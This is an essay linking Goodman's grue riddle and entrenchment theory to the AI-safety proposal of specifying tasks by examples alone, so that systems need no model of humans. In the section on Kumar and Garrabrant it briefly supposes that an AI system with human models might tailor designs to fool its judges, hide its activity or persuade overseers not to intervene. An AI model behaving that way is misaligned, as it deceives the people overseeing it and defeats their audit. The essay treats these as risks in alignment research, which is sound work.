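# Goodman's grue problem and the specification of AI tasks by examples alone

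## The proposal to avoid human models, and the argument against it

Specification by examples means telling a computer system what to do only by showing it inputs paired with the outputs it should produce. Spreadsheet software uses it so that people don't have to write programs. It also appeals to some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep capable AI systems from doing serious harm. They would like such systems to contain as little knowledge of human beings as possible, and examples seem to offer a way to assign a task without first teaching the system a human language.

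The philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", published in 1955, suggests that this plan may defeat its own purpose. Any finite set of examples fits many different rules. To pick out the rule its user had in mind, a system must already favour the sort of rule that people have in mind, and that preference may reintroduce knowledge of human beings.

### Learning a rule from examples

*Learning to Learn Programs from Examples* (Ellis and Gulwani, 2017) opens with a spreadsheet column of citations in untidy formats, from which a user wants to extract the years. The user fills in the first row by hand, entering "1993" for "Missing page numbers, 1993". In what computer scientists call programming by example, software responds by writing a short program and running it on the remaining rows.

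The rule in the user's head, "extract the year", is the intended task. Any rule that the system might adopt is a hypothesis, and a hypothesis is consistent if it gives the right output for every example so far. Ellis and Gulwani list four rivals to the intended task that are consistent with the user's single example. They come apart on the next two rows of the column:

| Rule | "Missing page numbers, 1993" | "64-67, 1995" | "1992 (1-27)" |
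|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 1993 | 64 | 1992 |
| Last number | 1993 | 1995 | 27 |
| First number after a comma | 1993 | 1995 | nothing |
| Always print "1993" | 1993 | 1993 | 1993 |
| The year | 1993 | 1995 | 1992 |

Ellis and Gulwani estimate that, in real use, roughly 10^100 distinct programs can be consistent with what the user has typed.

So the system has to prefer some consistent hypotheses to others, and the examples cannot supply the preference. The learner's prior is its ranking or weighting of hypotheses before it sees any examples. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on evidence, the weight of a hypothesis h after examples D is proportional to P(D|h) × P(h), where P(h) is its prior weight and P(D|h) is the probability that h gives to the examples. A consistent rule of the kind in the table gives them probability 1, so for two consistent rules,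 P(h₁|D) / P(h₂|D) = P(h₁) / P(h₂). The examples eliminate the rules that don't fit them, but they don't change the relative weights of the rules that remain. If a learner starts with three times as much weight on "first number" as on "the year", it still has three times as much after the user's example, and the second row comes out as 64.

Many learning systems have no explicit table of weights, so researchers use a wider term for them, inductive bias. Gordon and desJardins quote the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the instances. A programming language in which no program can print a constant has an inductive bias, since it excludes "always print 1993" before any examples are given. A neural network has one too, because its design and training procedure make some patterns easier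 for it to learn than others.

The same ambiguity arises outside spreadsheets. The entry *inductive ambiguity* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a classifier that learns from photographs of camouflaged tanks and of empty forest. The tank photographs happen to come from sunny days and the forest photographs from cloudy ones. "Contains a tank", "sunny day" and "bright pixels" all fit the examples, and "bright pixels" is by far the simplest. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* gives an example with text, where "The dog is in the meadow" can illustrate either sentences that mention an animal or sentences set outdoors.

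### Kumar and Garrabrant's case for doing without human models

In 2019 Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, published the post *Thoughts on Human Models*. They asked safety researchers to put more effort into designs for artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work) that function without human models.

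They use the term "human model" broadly, for any part of an AI system that represents human preferences, judgements or thinking, explicitly or implicitly. The term covers any model that the system learns from expressions of human values, such as stated preferences, observed behaviour or approval, and any model of the processes that produce those expressions. It also covers attempts to imitate other parts of human thinking, even when the aim is not to learn preferences. Their example is a machine-learning model that predicts very accurately whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome.

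Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures they use to judge what they are shown, and a human model captures those procedures. Suppose that engineers ask an AGI to design a city's mass transit system. They test it on an invented city, then on more outlandish ones, and the designs look sensible and have persuasive metrics. If the system has no model of people, a good-looking design is fair evidence of a good design, because the system could not have aimed to make it look good. If it does model human judgement, it may have fitted the design to the judges. The post compares this with a student who prepares from past papers instead of studying the material. As the student's score rises, it becomes a worse measure of what the student knows. Kumar and Garrabrant call what is lost an independent audit. Leaving out human models does not fully restore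 it, because engineers who reject odd designs and debug the system until the oddness goes away are also selecting, though more slowly, for designs that get past them.

Other reasons concern mistakes by the builders. If a system with an abstract objective, such as solving puzzles, is faulty, its misbehaviour has no special bearing on people. A faulty system that represents human values could do much worse. In the post's toy example, a flipped sign would make the system pursue the opposite of what people want. Good psychological knowledge would also help a misbehaving system hide its activity or persuade its overseers not to intervene. Kumar and Garrabrant write that, in the space of possible designs, modelling humans is "very close" to manipulating them. Even a system that represents human values correctly is vulnerable to extortion, because an outsider can threaten the things it cares about.

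The last two reasons apply to models that are more like simulated people. "Mind crime" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for mistreating morally relevant beings that exist inside a computation, and a sufficiently detailed model of a human might be such a being. The other reason is the risk of unexpected agents, since a system built to predict goal-directed creatures may develop goal-directed subsystems of its own. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling raises this risk only a little.

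An earlier version of the idea appears in Arbital's entry on the "behaviorist genie", an AI that understands material objects and technology but represents minds only through some restricted class of models. Two of the motives are the same: to keep the AI from manipulating users and to avoid creating models of people that are themselves sentient.

The post raises several difficulties with this proposal, the largest being that systems built without human models may not be very useful. Theorem proving and atomically precise manufacturing can be specified without mentioning people, but it is unclear how a system that excels at them would lead to a better future. In complex domains, nobody knows how to specify exactly the desired behaviour without modelling humans. Explicit objectives tend to omit things people care about, which is one reason researchers have moved towards indirect specifications.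 These leave the machine to work out what its users meant, which seems to require a human model.

Information about humans also gets into a system unintentionally. The problem of designing a transit system, for example, includes facts about the people who will ride it. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about its designer. And for some tasks, imitating human thinking may work best. Kumar and Garrabrant say their arguments are not decisive, but they think designers should decide early whether to use human models, because human modelling should be done very well or not at all.

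Garrabrant returned to the subject in February 2021, in a conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Bensinger (2021) published the transcript as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. By then, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed to oversight. He thought people inspecting the inside of a system might learn to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about humans, but he had little hope that they could tell innocent thoughts about humans from manipulative ones. A ban on all thoughts about humans would at least have a boundary that people could enforce. He thought the chance that systems without human models would suffice deserved attention, though he did not claim that they probably would.

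Shah agreed that oversight gets harder as a system's work gets closer to manipulation, though he was more optimistic about it. He mainly argued that human modelling comes in degrees, and that the degree depends chiefly on the task and much less on the source of the training feedback. A marketing system, for example, needs a great deal of knowledge about people, while a physics system needs little. Garrabrant persuaded him to amend this, because trainers who judge how a system reasons, as well as what it concludes, give it information about themselves. Shah accepted that this might multiply the human information tenfold for physics, a number he said he had made up, but would add perhaps one per cent for sales. He still held that an AI system always needs some information about human preferences if it is to do something people like.

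### Why examples look attractive

Anyone persuaded by Kumar and Garrabrant will have trouble assigning a task in the usual ways. Formal objectives are fragile. Instructions in English work only on a system that understands English, and today's systems learn it from vast amounts of human writing. Kumar and Garrabrant warn about this sort of training data. They expect an AI trained in a virtual environment to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

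Examples seem to avoid both problems. The person giving them only has to produce correct outputs, without stating the rule. The system needs no vocabulary, because inputs and outputs can be molecular structures or arrangements of machine parts. People use their judgement only once, to produce a fixed set of labels, and the system never has to predict whether somebody would approve. Kumar and Garrabrant ask for useful tasks in a well-specified form that does not depend on humans, and a file of input-output pairs seems at first to provide that form.

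They do not propose this themselves. The nearest published version is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment. In *Task identification problem* (2016), he asks how to communicate a task to an AGI that carries out limited jobs on request. He suggests that if the AGI's algorithm is already fixed, its builders may have to work with whatever representation of tasks it has, and so use labelled training cases because language is unavailable. He treats this as a limit the architecture might impose. He also mentions, as another possible constraint, that the AGI might be a behaviorist genie.

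### The objection in five steps

A comment by Shah under Kumar and Garrabrant's post comes closest to stating the objection in print. He measures information about what humans want in bits, each of which halves the set of behaviours a system might have, so twenty bits single out one behaviour from about a million. He argued that the most useful systems are those that obtain and correctly interpret the most bits. But a system with a good idea of the desired behaviour already understands humans very well, he said, and so has a human model, though it may be implicit. A system without human models would have fewer bits to use and so would be less useful. Shah allowed a possible exception for tool-like systems with formal specifications, but expected their usefulness to be limited. In the 2021 conversation he said that he stood by these comments.

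Shah's accounting covers every way of conveying a task, but it does not settle how many of the bits a set of examples could supply and how many the system must already have. The learner's prior is important to that division. Outside AI safety, Gulwani, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say in *Inductive Programming Meets the Real World* that programs can be learnable from few examples because users and systems share background knowledge. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, contend that AI systems must share human concepts before anyone can try to give them human values. One of their examples is a classifier that had learned to use the label "wolf" for the snow behind the wolves. They regard shared concepts as a goal, whereas Kumar and Garrabrant count them as a drawback.

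Goodman defined the predicate "grue" to be true of things examined before a time t if they are green, and of all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Something besides the evidence must explain why people are confident that all emeralds are green. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) connects this puzzle with deep learning, where networks can rely on image features that humans find incomprehensible.

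Assembled from these parts, the argument runs:

1. Any finite set of examples fits many different rules.
2. The learner therefore needs a prior, or some other inductive bias, to choose among the rules that fit.
3. To recover the intended task, the prior must favour roughly the predicates that humans favour.
4. Such a prior can come only from information about humans.
5. A prior holding that information is a human model.

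If all five steps hold, a system that reliably learns intended tasks from examples contains a human model, and the attempt to do without one has failed. Goodman is a source only for steps 1 and 2. Rane and colleagues make a claim close to step 3, and Shah's comment is close to the last two steps but doesn't mention priors. Garrabrant's remarks in the 2021 conversation bear on step 5. He had been using statistical dependence between a system and humans as a rough guide to whether the system models them. When a listener objected that this standard was too easy to meet, he replied that he had not meant it as the test.

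The next section covers Goodman's riddle and his own answer to it, the source of steps 1 and 2. The section on what examples leave open considers how far those two steps hold as the examples multiply. The section on simplicity discusses the main alternative to step 3, which is that a preference for short rules could replace human concepts. Two sections bear on step 4: one on where the priors of working program-learning systems come from, and one on whether different learners of the same world arrive at the same predicates anyway. For step 5, a separate section discusses whether a prior that matches human concepts is a model of humans. The section after that covers natural language, the method that examples were supposed to replace.

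## Goodman's riddle and his own answer to it

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) first presented his riddle in 1946. Its best-known form is in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), which starts from a problem David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. Hume argued that nobody can prove that the future will resemble the past, so nobody can guarantee that predictions from past observations will come true. Goodman thought it a mistake to want such a guarantee, because deductive logic has none either. Logicians test rules of deduction against the inferences people accept, and test inferences against the rules. When a rule and an inference conflict, they drop the one they are more willing to give up. Goodman wanted induction treated the same way, with a set of rules that fits the predictions people count as reasonable and excludes the ones they count as absurd.

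Logicians can tell valid deductions from invalid ones by their grammatical form, but they can't tell good inductions from bad ones this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) illustrates this with two of Goodman's examples. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, that is some reason to think that all pieces of copper do. If one man in a room is a third son, that is no reason to think that every man in the room is one. The two inferences have the same form. Goodman called a hypothesis "lawlike" if its instances support it, as in the copper case, and he wanted to know what makes a hypothesis lawlike. He used grue to show how hard this question is.

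### Green and grue

Goodman's definition of grue, with t standing for any moment that has not yet come, has two halves joined by "or":

x is grue = (someone examines x before t, and x is green) or (nobody examines x before t, and x is blue).

Suppose a gemologist examines a thousand emeralds before t and records each one as "green". The gemologist could just as truthfully have recorded each one as "grue", so the records support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally.

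The green hypothesis implies that emeralds first examined after t are green, while the grue hypothesis implies that they are blue. A predicate that covers green things examined before t, and square things otherwise, fits the notebook just as well and implies that the remaining emeralds are square. Goodman concluded that if any predicate is allowed, the same observations support any prediction.

On Goodman's definition, no emerald changes colour at t, though readers often think it implies a change, a misreading Goodman later complained about. An emerald examined before t is green and grue for as long as it exists. If the grue hypothesis is true, the blue emeralds have been blue all along, in the ground where nobody had looked at them. Goodman acknowledged that other writers use a different definition, on which a thing is grue at a given moment if it is green then and the moment is before t,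 or if it is blue then and the moment is after t. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, uses this simpler version. With it, "all emeralds are always grue" does imply a change of colour at t. Goodman thought that basically the same riddle arises either way, but the original is harder to dismiss, since one cannot object that stones don't suddenly turn blue.

### Repairs that fail

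The definition of grue mentions a time and the definition of green does not, which is the first difference most people notice. This might suggest a rule that a respectable hypothesis should contain no term for a particular time, place or thing. Goodman pointed out that "all emeralds are grue" satisfies this rule, because the time appears only in the definition of "grue". Anyone can hide a place in the same way, by coining a single word for "man in this room", so the rule restricts only the wording of a hypothesis.

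Extending the ban to every hypothesis equivalent to one containing such a term would exclude all hypotheses. For example, "all grass is green" is equivalent to "all grass in London or elsewhere is green", which mentions London.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed in 1947 to apply the test to predicates instead. A predicate would be fit for induction if it is purely qualitative, meaning that its definition refers to no particular time or place. Goodman replied by introducing a partner for grue. A thing is bleen if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is green. Between them the four words classify things like this:

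| | Someone examines it before t | Nobody examines it before t |
|---|---|---|
| A green thing | green and grue | green and bleen |
| A blue thing | blue and bleen | blue and grue |

The top row contains all the green things. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen, and had never heard the word "green", could pick out that row as follows:

x is green = (someone examines x before t, and x is grue) or (nobody examines x before t, and x is bleen).

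For a speaker who starts with "grue" and "bleen", the definitions of "green" and "blue" have to mention a time. These definitions have exactly the same form as the definitions of "grue" and "bleen" in terms of "green" and "blue". Which pair counts as qualitative depends on which pair the speaker starts with, and Carnap's test gives no reason to start with one or the other.

The test is also too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* notes that the predicate "occurring within 30 milliseconds of the big bang" refers to a particular time but is legitimately used in scientific inference.

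A ban on disjunctive predicates, those defined with an "or", fails because which predicates are disjunctive depends on the language. As the table shows, a speaker of English uses an "or" to define "grue", while a speaker of the other language uses one to define "green". A computer program that counts the "or"s in a definition will therefore favour whichever predicates its programmer chose as primitive. The section on simplicity discusses the related idea that the simpler hypothesis should win.

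Another proposal appeals to how people learn words rather than to definitions. A child learns "green" when somebody points at green things, and can then recognise green without knowing the date. Grue seems different, because one has to know whether t has passed. Hilary Putnam, a colleague of Goodman's at Harvard, answered this in his foreword to the fourth edition of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1983). He imagined an instrument containing a clock that flashes a red light if it is scanning something green before t or something blue after t. A person holding the instrument can tell from the light whether a thing is grue without knowing the time. A creature with such an instrument in place of an eye could learn the word "grue" from pointing.

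A further weakness of the appeal to pointing is that it takes for granted the ability it should explain. All the pointing takes place before t, so every green sample is also grue, and a child who learns the right word from the samples must already be disposed to generalise to green things. This weakness is important to the argument about AI because pointing at samples and saying "green" is specification by examples.

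The most promising later repair relies on what would have been true of an examined emerald if nobody had examined it before t. It would still have been green, but it would not have been grue, since an unexamined green thing is bleen. Being grue depends on the act of examining in a way that being green does not, and a sensible person doesn't generalise a feature that the sampling itself produced. A defender of grue may insist that the unexamined stone would still have been grue, and therefore blue. *Counterfactuals and Grue* points out that someone who says this disagrees with everyone else about how the world works, whereas a speaker who merely starts from different primitive words agrees with them about the facts.

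This repair makes real progress on the philosophical riddle, but it gives limited help to a machine that has only examples to learn from. It works for a learner that already has beliefs about which properties depend on being looked at, and the gemologist's notebook doesn't supply those beliefs.

### Entrenchment

Goodman answers the riddle by looking at the history of how the predicate "grue" has been used, instead of searching for a defect in the predicate itself. He calls a predicate projectible if people may properly extend it from observed cases to unobserved ones, and he proposes to identify projectible predicates by checking which ones people have in fact extended.

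The basic notion is actual projection, which means adopting a hypothesis after checking some of its instances and before checking the rest. A false or silly hypothesis counts as long as somebody really made the prediction. "All emeralds are grue" doesn't count, because people didn't project it, even though they could have whenever they projected "all emeralds are green".

At a given time, a hypothesis is supported if it has at least one positive instance, violated if it has at least one negative instance, and exhausted if no instances are left to check. Before t, both emerald hypotheses are supported, unviolated and unexhausted, so these terms alone do not distinguish them.

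Goodman distinguishes "green" from "grue" by entrenchment, describing "green" as a "veteran of earlier and many more projections". Strictly, this record belongs to the class of green things, so projections of other words for the same class, such as the French "vert" or a physicist's technical term, count for "green" too. Entrenchment therefore differs from familiarity. A newly coined word can be well entrenched if it picks out a class that people have long made predictions about, and a very common word can be poorly entrenched if people rarely generalise with it.

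Goodman's main rule then applies to two conflicting hypotheses that are both supported, unviolated and unexhausted. The better entrenched one overrides the other, unless it conflicts with a hypothesis that is still better entrenched. This exception stops a hypothesis that has already been overridden from eliminating others. The rule eliminates "all emeralds are grue" because "all emeralds are green" is better entrenched.

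The rule sorts hypotheses into three classes. A hypothesis is projectible if it is supported, unviolated and unexhausted and every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden. It is unprojectible if it is unsupported, violated, exhausted or overridden. It is nonprojectible if it and a conflicting hypothesis both pass all the tests and neither overrides the other. In that case Goodman's theory gives no basis for choosing a prediction, and the person has to look for more evidence.

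Real tasks often fall under the third verdict. In the spreadsheet column from Ellis and Gulwani, "the year" and "the last number" both fit the user's one example, and people have generalised about both for centuries. Entrenchment gives a reason to discard the many bizarre rules, but it helps much less in choosing among the ordinary ones, which are the rules a user is likely to mean.

Goodman knew that a rule favouring old predicates could stifle science, which constantly needs new ones. His theory permits new predicates that do not conflict with better entrenched ones. It also lets a new predicate inherit entrenchment from what he calls its parents, which are predicates that apply to the class it picks out, taken as a whole. "Army division" is a parent of "soldier in the 26th division" because it applies to the 26th division. Even if nobody has ever made a prediction about soldiers in the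 26th division, people have made many about army divisions, and the new predicate inherits some entrenchment from these. Inherited entrenchment decides between two predicates only when their own records of past use are about equal.

Parent predicates also connect hypotheses. Goodman asks the reader to imagine a stack of bags of marbles. Someone empties several bags and finds that some contain only black marbles and the others only white. The person then draws a single black marble from a new bag. One marble is ordinarily very little evidence, but here it seems reasonable to conclude that all the marbles in the new bag are black.

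A more general hypothesis, that every bag in the stack is uniform in colour, justifies the conclusion. Goodman calls it an overhypothesis of the narrower hypothesis that every marble in this bag is black. "Bag in the stack" is a parent of "marble in this bag", and "uniform in colour" is a parent of "black". The overhypothesis doesn't imply that this bag is black, since a uniform bag could be white or green. It reduces the possibilities to one for each colour, and we can then tell from the single marble which one is right. The earlier bags are therefore relevant even though they contain no marble from the new bag. If they had all held mixtures, the same black marble would have been almost no evidence about the rest of its bag.

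The overhypothesis needs its own supporting evidence and can have another overhypothesis above it, such as one about stacks in general. In the terms of the previous section, it lets a learner acquire an inductive bias from experience.

### Objections to entrenchment

In *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, Kahane (1965) offered two kinds of counterexample, one to the theory as a whole and the other to particular rules essential to it. In a later exchange with Robert Ackermann, he criticized two of these rules, which Goodman then used to eliminate hypotheses. He argued that nobody could make clear the notion of conflict used in the first rule, and that the proposed revisions of the second were too strong.

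"All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" do not logically contradict each other, since both would be true if people examined every emerald in the universe before t. They conflict only on the assumption that some emeralds remain unexamined. So a person who applies the rule must already have some opinion about the unobserved part of the world, although the theory was supposed to guide such opinions.

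In 1970, Goodman, Robert Schwartz and Israel Scheffler responded by replacing the separate eliminations with the single overriding rule and three verdicts described above. Objections to the old second rule do not apply to this version. The difficulty about conflict is reduced because people usually know that some emeralds are still underground, but a fully explicit theory would have to state that knowledge. Andrzej Zabludowski made further attacks between 1974 and 1982. Dorst considers the attacks ingenious and the replies by Goodman and Joseph Ullian equally brilliant.

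The more common complaint is that a history of use is an accident. If people had happened to project grue, projecting it would be acceptable on Goodman's theory. Dorst distinguishes saying which inductions are acceptable from saying why they are. Most philosophers want the explanation too, which Goodman does not offer. He would have denied that there is anything more to want. On his view, people need not marvel at their luck in having entrenched the right predicates, because "the well entrenched predicates have thereby become the right ones". He still held this view decades later, when he argued (Goodman 1984) that a valid induction needs right categories as well as the right formal relations between sentences. He said that categories are neither true nor false, but that wrong ones make an induction invalid even if its conclusion is true.

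A defender can add that predicates like grue have a poor track record. For any past date, we can construct a predicate that switches from green to blue on that date, and anyone who had relied on it would have been wrong about the next emerald. This is a sensible reason to distrust the next such predicate, but it is itself an induction from past switching dates to future ones. It also classes the failed predicates as "predicates that switch", a description that a native speaker of grue would apply to green.

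The complaint that entrenchment is accidental matters much less to someone who wants a machine to carry out a task. A user who gives examples wants the machine to find the rule the user has in mind. If people had entrenched grue, the user would probably mean grue, and a machine that answered "green" would have the wrong rule. The machine therefore needs an accurate description of how people project, whether or not anybody can justify projecting that way.

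Dorst's own objection is more damaging to this use of the theory. Everything that people called green before t was also grue. To count their predictions as projections of the class of green things, one must already know how their word applies to cases they never met, and their past use of it fits both green and grue. Dorst concludes that the facts about entrenchment are no easier to discover than the facts about nature they were meant to replace. A machine with a complete log of past human projections would still have to determine which classes people were projecting.

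### Fodor and Putnam on where the ordering comes from

Goodman's theory ranks hypotheses by the past use of their predicates. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought the riddle showed that some ranking must exist before any predicate is used. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he described learning a concept as forming hypotheses about it and testing them. Since the evidence always fits many hypotheses, the learner needs a ranking of them. If the learner acquired that ranking by induction, the earlier induction needed a ranking too, because its evidence also fitted many hypotheses. To stop the regress, at least one ranking must be innate.

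In the same foreword, Putnam objected to treating this as the lesson of Goodman's work. The ordering that Goodman describes is a product of cultural history, and it includes predicates that nobody is born with, such as "conducts electricity". It depends on what people have predicted and in what words, and it changes as they adopt new predicates and abandon old ones.

Fodor's and Putnam's positions are less opposed than they sound, because Fodor's argument concerns the preferences a learner starts with, and Putnam's concerns what people have done with them since. Fodor's regress shows that a learner must begin with some preferences, but it doesn't show that they stay the same. Goodman wrote of the mind as "in motion from the start", making spontaneous predictions in many directions and gradually correcting them, but he never tried to describe the start itself. Something must make some of those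 predictions more spontaneous than others, and W. V. Quine, a friend and collaborator of Goodman's, held that it was an innate sense of similarity.

They have different consequences for a machine. If Fodor is right, every learning machine has an ordering that it did not learn, and its designers put it there, deliberately or not. His argument does not determine what that ordering contains. It might be quite small, and designers might arrive at it without studying people. If the innate human ordering were all a machine needed to understand its users, engineers could perhaps install it once and leave out everything else about humans.

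On Putnam's reading, the innate human ordering would not be enough, because a machine with nothing else would be in the position of an infant, and no infant has the concept of a calendar year. The user who typed "1993" meant a predicate that people developed over centuries of keeping calendars and citing books. To favour that predicate, the machine would need some trace of that history, or experience that leads it to the same predicate. It would also need to keep up with changes in the predicates that users rely on. A community of machines with no access to the human record could build up a record of its own, and by Goodman's standard its entrenched predicates would be right for it. Those predicates would help it understand human examples only to the extent that they happened to match the human ones.

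Putnam's reading therefore better supports the claim that a suitable prior requires information about humans. It does not establish this, because a learner could get part of the ordering from the world.

### A model that learns which features to project

*Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (2007), by the cognitive scientists Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, gives a precise account of how a learner might do this. It applies a statistical model with several levels of knowledge to Goodman's example of the bags of marbles.

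The data are counts of the marbles drawn from each bag. Level 1 is knowledge about individual bags: for bag i, a set of proportions θᵢ, such as 60 per cent black and 40 per cent white. Level 2 is knowledge about bags in general, and it consists of two quantities. β is the average mix of colours across the whole stack. α measures how far the individual bags resemble that average. When α is small, each bag is nearly all one colour, and when α is large, each bag has about the same mix as the stack. A pair of values for α and β is an overhypothesis. Level 3, a number λ, fixes what the learner expects about α before seeing any marbles. In symbols:

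α ~ Exponential(λ)  
β ~ Dirichlet(1)  
θᵢ ~ Dirichlet(αβ)  
yᵢ ~ Multinomial(θᵢ)

The sign ~ means "is drawn from", and yᵢ is the counts from bag i. The Dirichlet distribution is a standard distribution over sets of proportions. Kemp and colleagues set λ to 1, which makes the expected value of α equal to 1, and treated every average colour mix as equally likely at the outset.

A short formula shows what α does. Let b be the proportion of black in the average mix β. If a learner has drawn n marbles from a new bag, k of them black, then for given values of α and b its estimate of the proportion of black marbles in the bag is

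(αb + k) / (α + n).

If the learner draws a single black marble, k and n are both 1. With α = 1 and b = 0.5, the estimate is 1.5/2, or 0.75. With α = 0.02 and the same b, it is 1.01/1.02, or about 0.99. With α = 20 and b = 0.25, it is 6/21, or about 0.29. The same marble leads to very different estimates, depending on what the learner believes about bags in general.

Kemp and colleagues compared the model with an experiment by Richard Nisbett and colleagues (1983). Participants were asked to imagine visiting an island and meeting one member of an unfamiliar tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. They concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin, but gave a much lower estimate for obesity. They explained that members of a tribe tend to share a skin colour but differ in weight.

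To give the model comparable experience, Kemp and colleagues supplied it with data on 20 members from each of 20 tribes. Half of the tribes were entirely brown-skinned and half entirely white, while obesity rates within tribes ranged from 10 to 40 per cent. The model inferred a small α for skin colour and a large one for obesity. After observing one brown-skinned member of a new tribe, it put the expected proportion with brown skin at 0.99, but it predicted that most of the tribe was obese only after observing many more obese members. A conventional model, with α and β fixed in advance, gave 0.75 for skin colour and the same figure for obesity, because it could not use the previous 20 tribes to learn about a new one.

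The other main test concerned the "shape bias". By about 24 months, children who hear a name for a new object extend it to objects of the same shape in preference to objects of the same colour or texture. Linda Smith and colleagues (2002) had taught this bias to children of 17 months. Over eight weeks, the children played with two objects from each of four made-up categories while an experimenter called them by names such as "zup". The two objects in a category had the same shape but differed in size, texture and colour.

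The children then had to choose which of three objects belonged with a given one. They chose the match in shape 88 per cent of the time when the given object came from a category they had trained on, and 70 per cent of the time when it came from a new category. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 66 and 65 per cent. Children do not normally pass the test with new categories even at 19 months. The model, trained on the same eight objects, also preferred the shape match in both tests, slightly more strongly for the familiar categories.

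The model also explains why so few objects were enough. Kemp and colleagues divided 64 marbles evenly among different numbers of single-coloured bags. With 32 marbles from each of two bags, the model's predictions were confident for those two bags but uncertain for bags in general. Its confidence that bags are uniform was highest with two marbles from each of 32 bags. With one marble from each of 64 bags, it learned nothing about uniformity, because a single marble cannot show whether the others in its bag match it. For a fixed number of examples, then, the best way to teach an overhypothesis is to give two from each of as many categories as possible.

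In some simulations the model was more certain about bags in general than about any particular bag. This is relevant to Fodor's argument because psychologists often assume that abstract knowledge is innate if it appears early in childhood. Kemp and colleagues suggest that children may learn some of this knowledge from experience, and learn it faster than the details.

An extended version of the model sorts categories into kinds without a preset number of kinds. After two examples from each of four categories, it separated solid objects from non-solid substances. It then generalised by shape for a new solid and by material for a new substance, much as children do before the age of three.

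*Learning Overhypotheses* (2006), an earlier conference version by Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, states that to learn an overhypothesis is to learn a prior. Examples from earlier tasks may supply the prior that the examples of one task cannot. Some of those earlier tasks need not involve people, as when marbles come already sorted into bags. In the shape-bias experiment, however, people did the sorting. When Smith and colleagues ran a condition without names, the children did not extend the bias to new categories. Kemp and colleagues' model predicts that failure only if the children had not realised which objects belonged together. Either way, the children's new bias depended on an adult who grouped the objects by human categories.

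Kemp and colleagues write that some overhypotheses must be innate, because the prior at the highest level always has to come from somewhere other than the data. Adding a level moves the unlearned part up and can make it much simpler. They hope it becomes so simple that nobody would object to it, but they say it is not yet clear whether this will work.

The model also relies on unlearned knowledge at a lower level. Its data come already divided into colour, shape, texture and size, and Kemp and colleagues assume that it can recognise a new shape as a shape. It learns which of these features to project, but the features themselves are given to it. Suppose a programmer replaced "black" with "blite", meaning black if drawn before t and white otherwise, and replaced "white" with the opposite. Every count from the bags emptied before t would stay the same, so the model would learn with the same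 confidence that bags are uniform in blite and its opposite. After one black marble drawn from a new bag before t, it would predict that 99 per cent of the marbles drawn from that bag after t would be blite, and therefore white.

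## What examples leave open, and what more examples can settle

A small version of Arbital's tank classifier lets us check steps 1 and 2 of the objection by counting. Suppose a photograph has just three features, each present or absent: a tank, sunshine, and a north-facing camera. This makes 2³ = 8 kinds of photograph. A rule assigns yes or no to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. "Contains a tank" is one and "sunny" is another, and most of the rest have no short name in English.

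The user labels four photographs, and all the tanks happen to be in sunshine:

| Tank | Sunshine | Faces north | User's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| no | no | yes | no |
| no | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | |
| yes | no | no | |
| no | yes | yes | |
| no | yes | no | |

Each label halves the number of consistent rules, from 256 to 128, 64, 32 and then 16. The remaining 16 rules are the 2⁴ ways of filling in the four blanks. For any one blank, 8 of them give yes and 8 give no. A learner that weights the 16 rules equally therefore gives yes and no equal probability for a tank on a cloudy day.

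### No free lunch

Whatever a learner predicts for the four blanks, all four predictions are right under one of the 16 rules, three under four rules, two under six, one under four, and none under the remaining rule. The average is two out of four, the same as for coin tosses. In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved general results of this kind, now called the no-free-lunch theorems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a version for tasks with two labels: averaged over all possible ways of labelling the inputs, every learning algorithm has an expected error of one half on inputs outside its training examples. Wolpert concluded that cross-validation, the standard practice of testing candidates on held-back examples and keeping the best, has no more formal justification than keeping the candidate that does worst.

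The average in the theorem gives every labelling equal weight, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that Wolpert never justified this. Equal weighting amounts to assuming that the labels already seen carry no information about the others, which is why all learners then do equally badly. But the rules that users might have in mind are not equally likely. Someone who labels photographs of tanks is far more likely to mean "tank" than a rule that accepts cloudy tanks only when the camera faces north. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives a general formula in which a learner's success depends on how well its preferences among rules match the rules that actually occur. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter argue that one universal bias could succeed in all interesting domains, a proposal discussed in the next section.

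Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker result that doesn't rely on averaging and is enough for step 2. For every algorithm that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well. In the tank case, a user who meant tanks and a user who meant sunshine give the same four labels, but the first wants "yes" for the cloudy tank and the second wants "no". No learner that is given only the labels can satisfy both.

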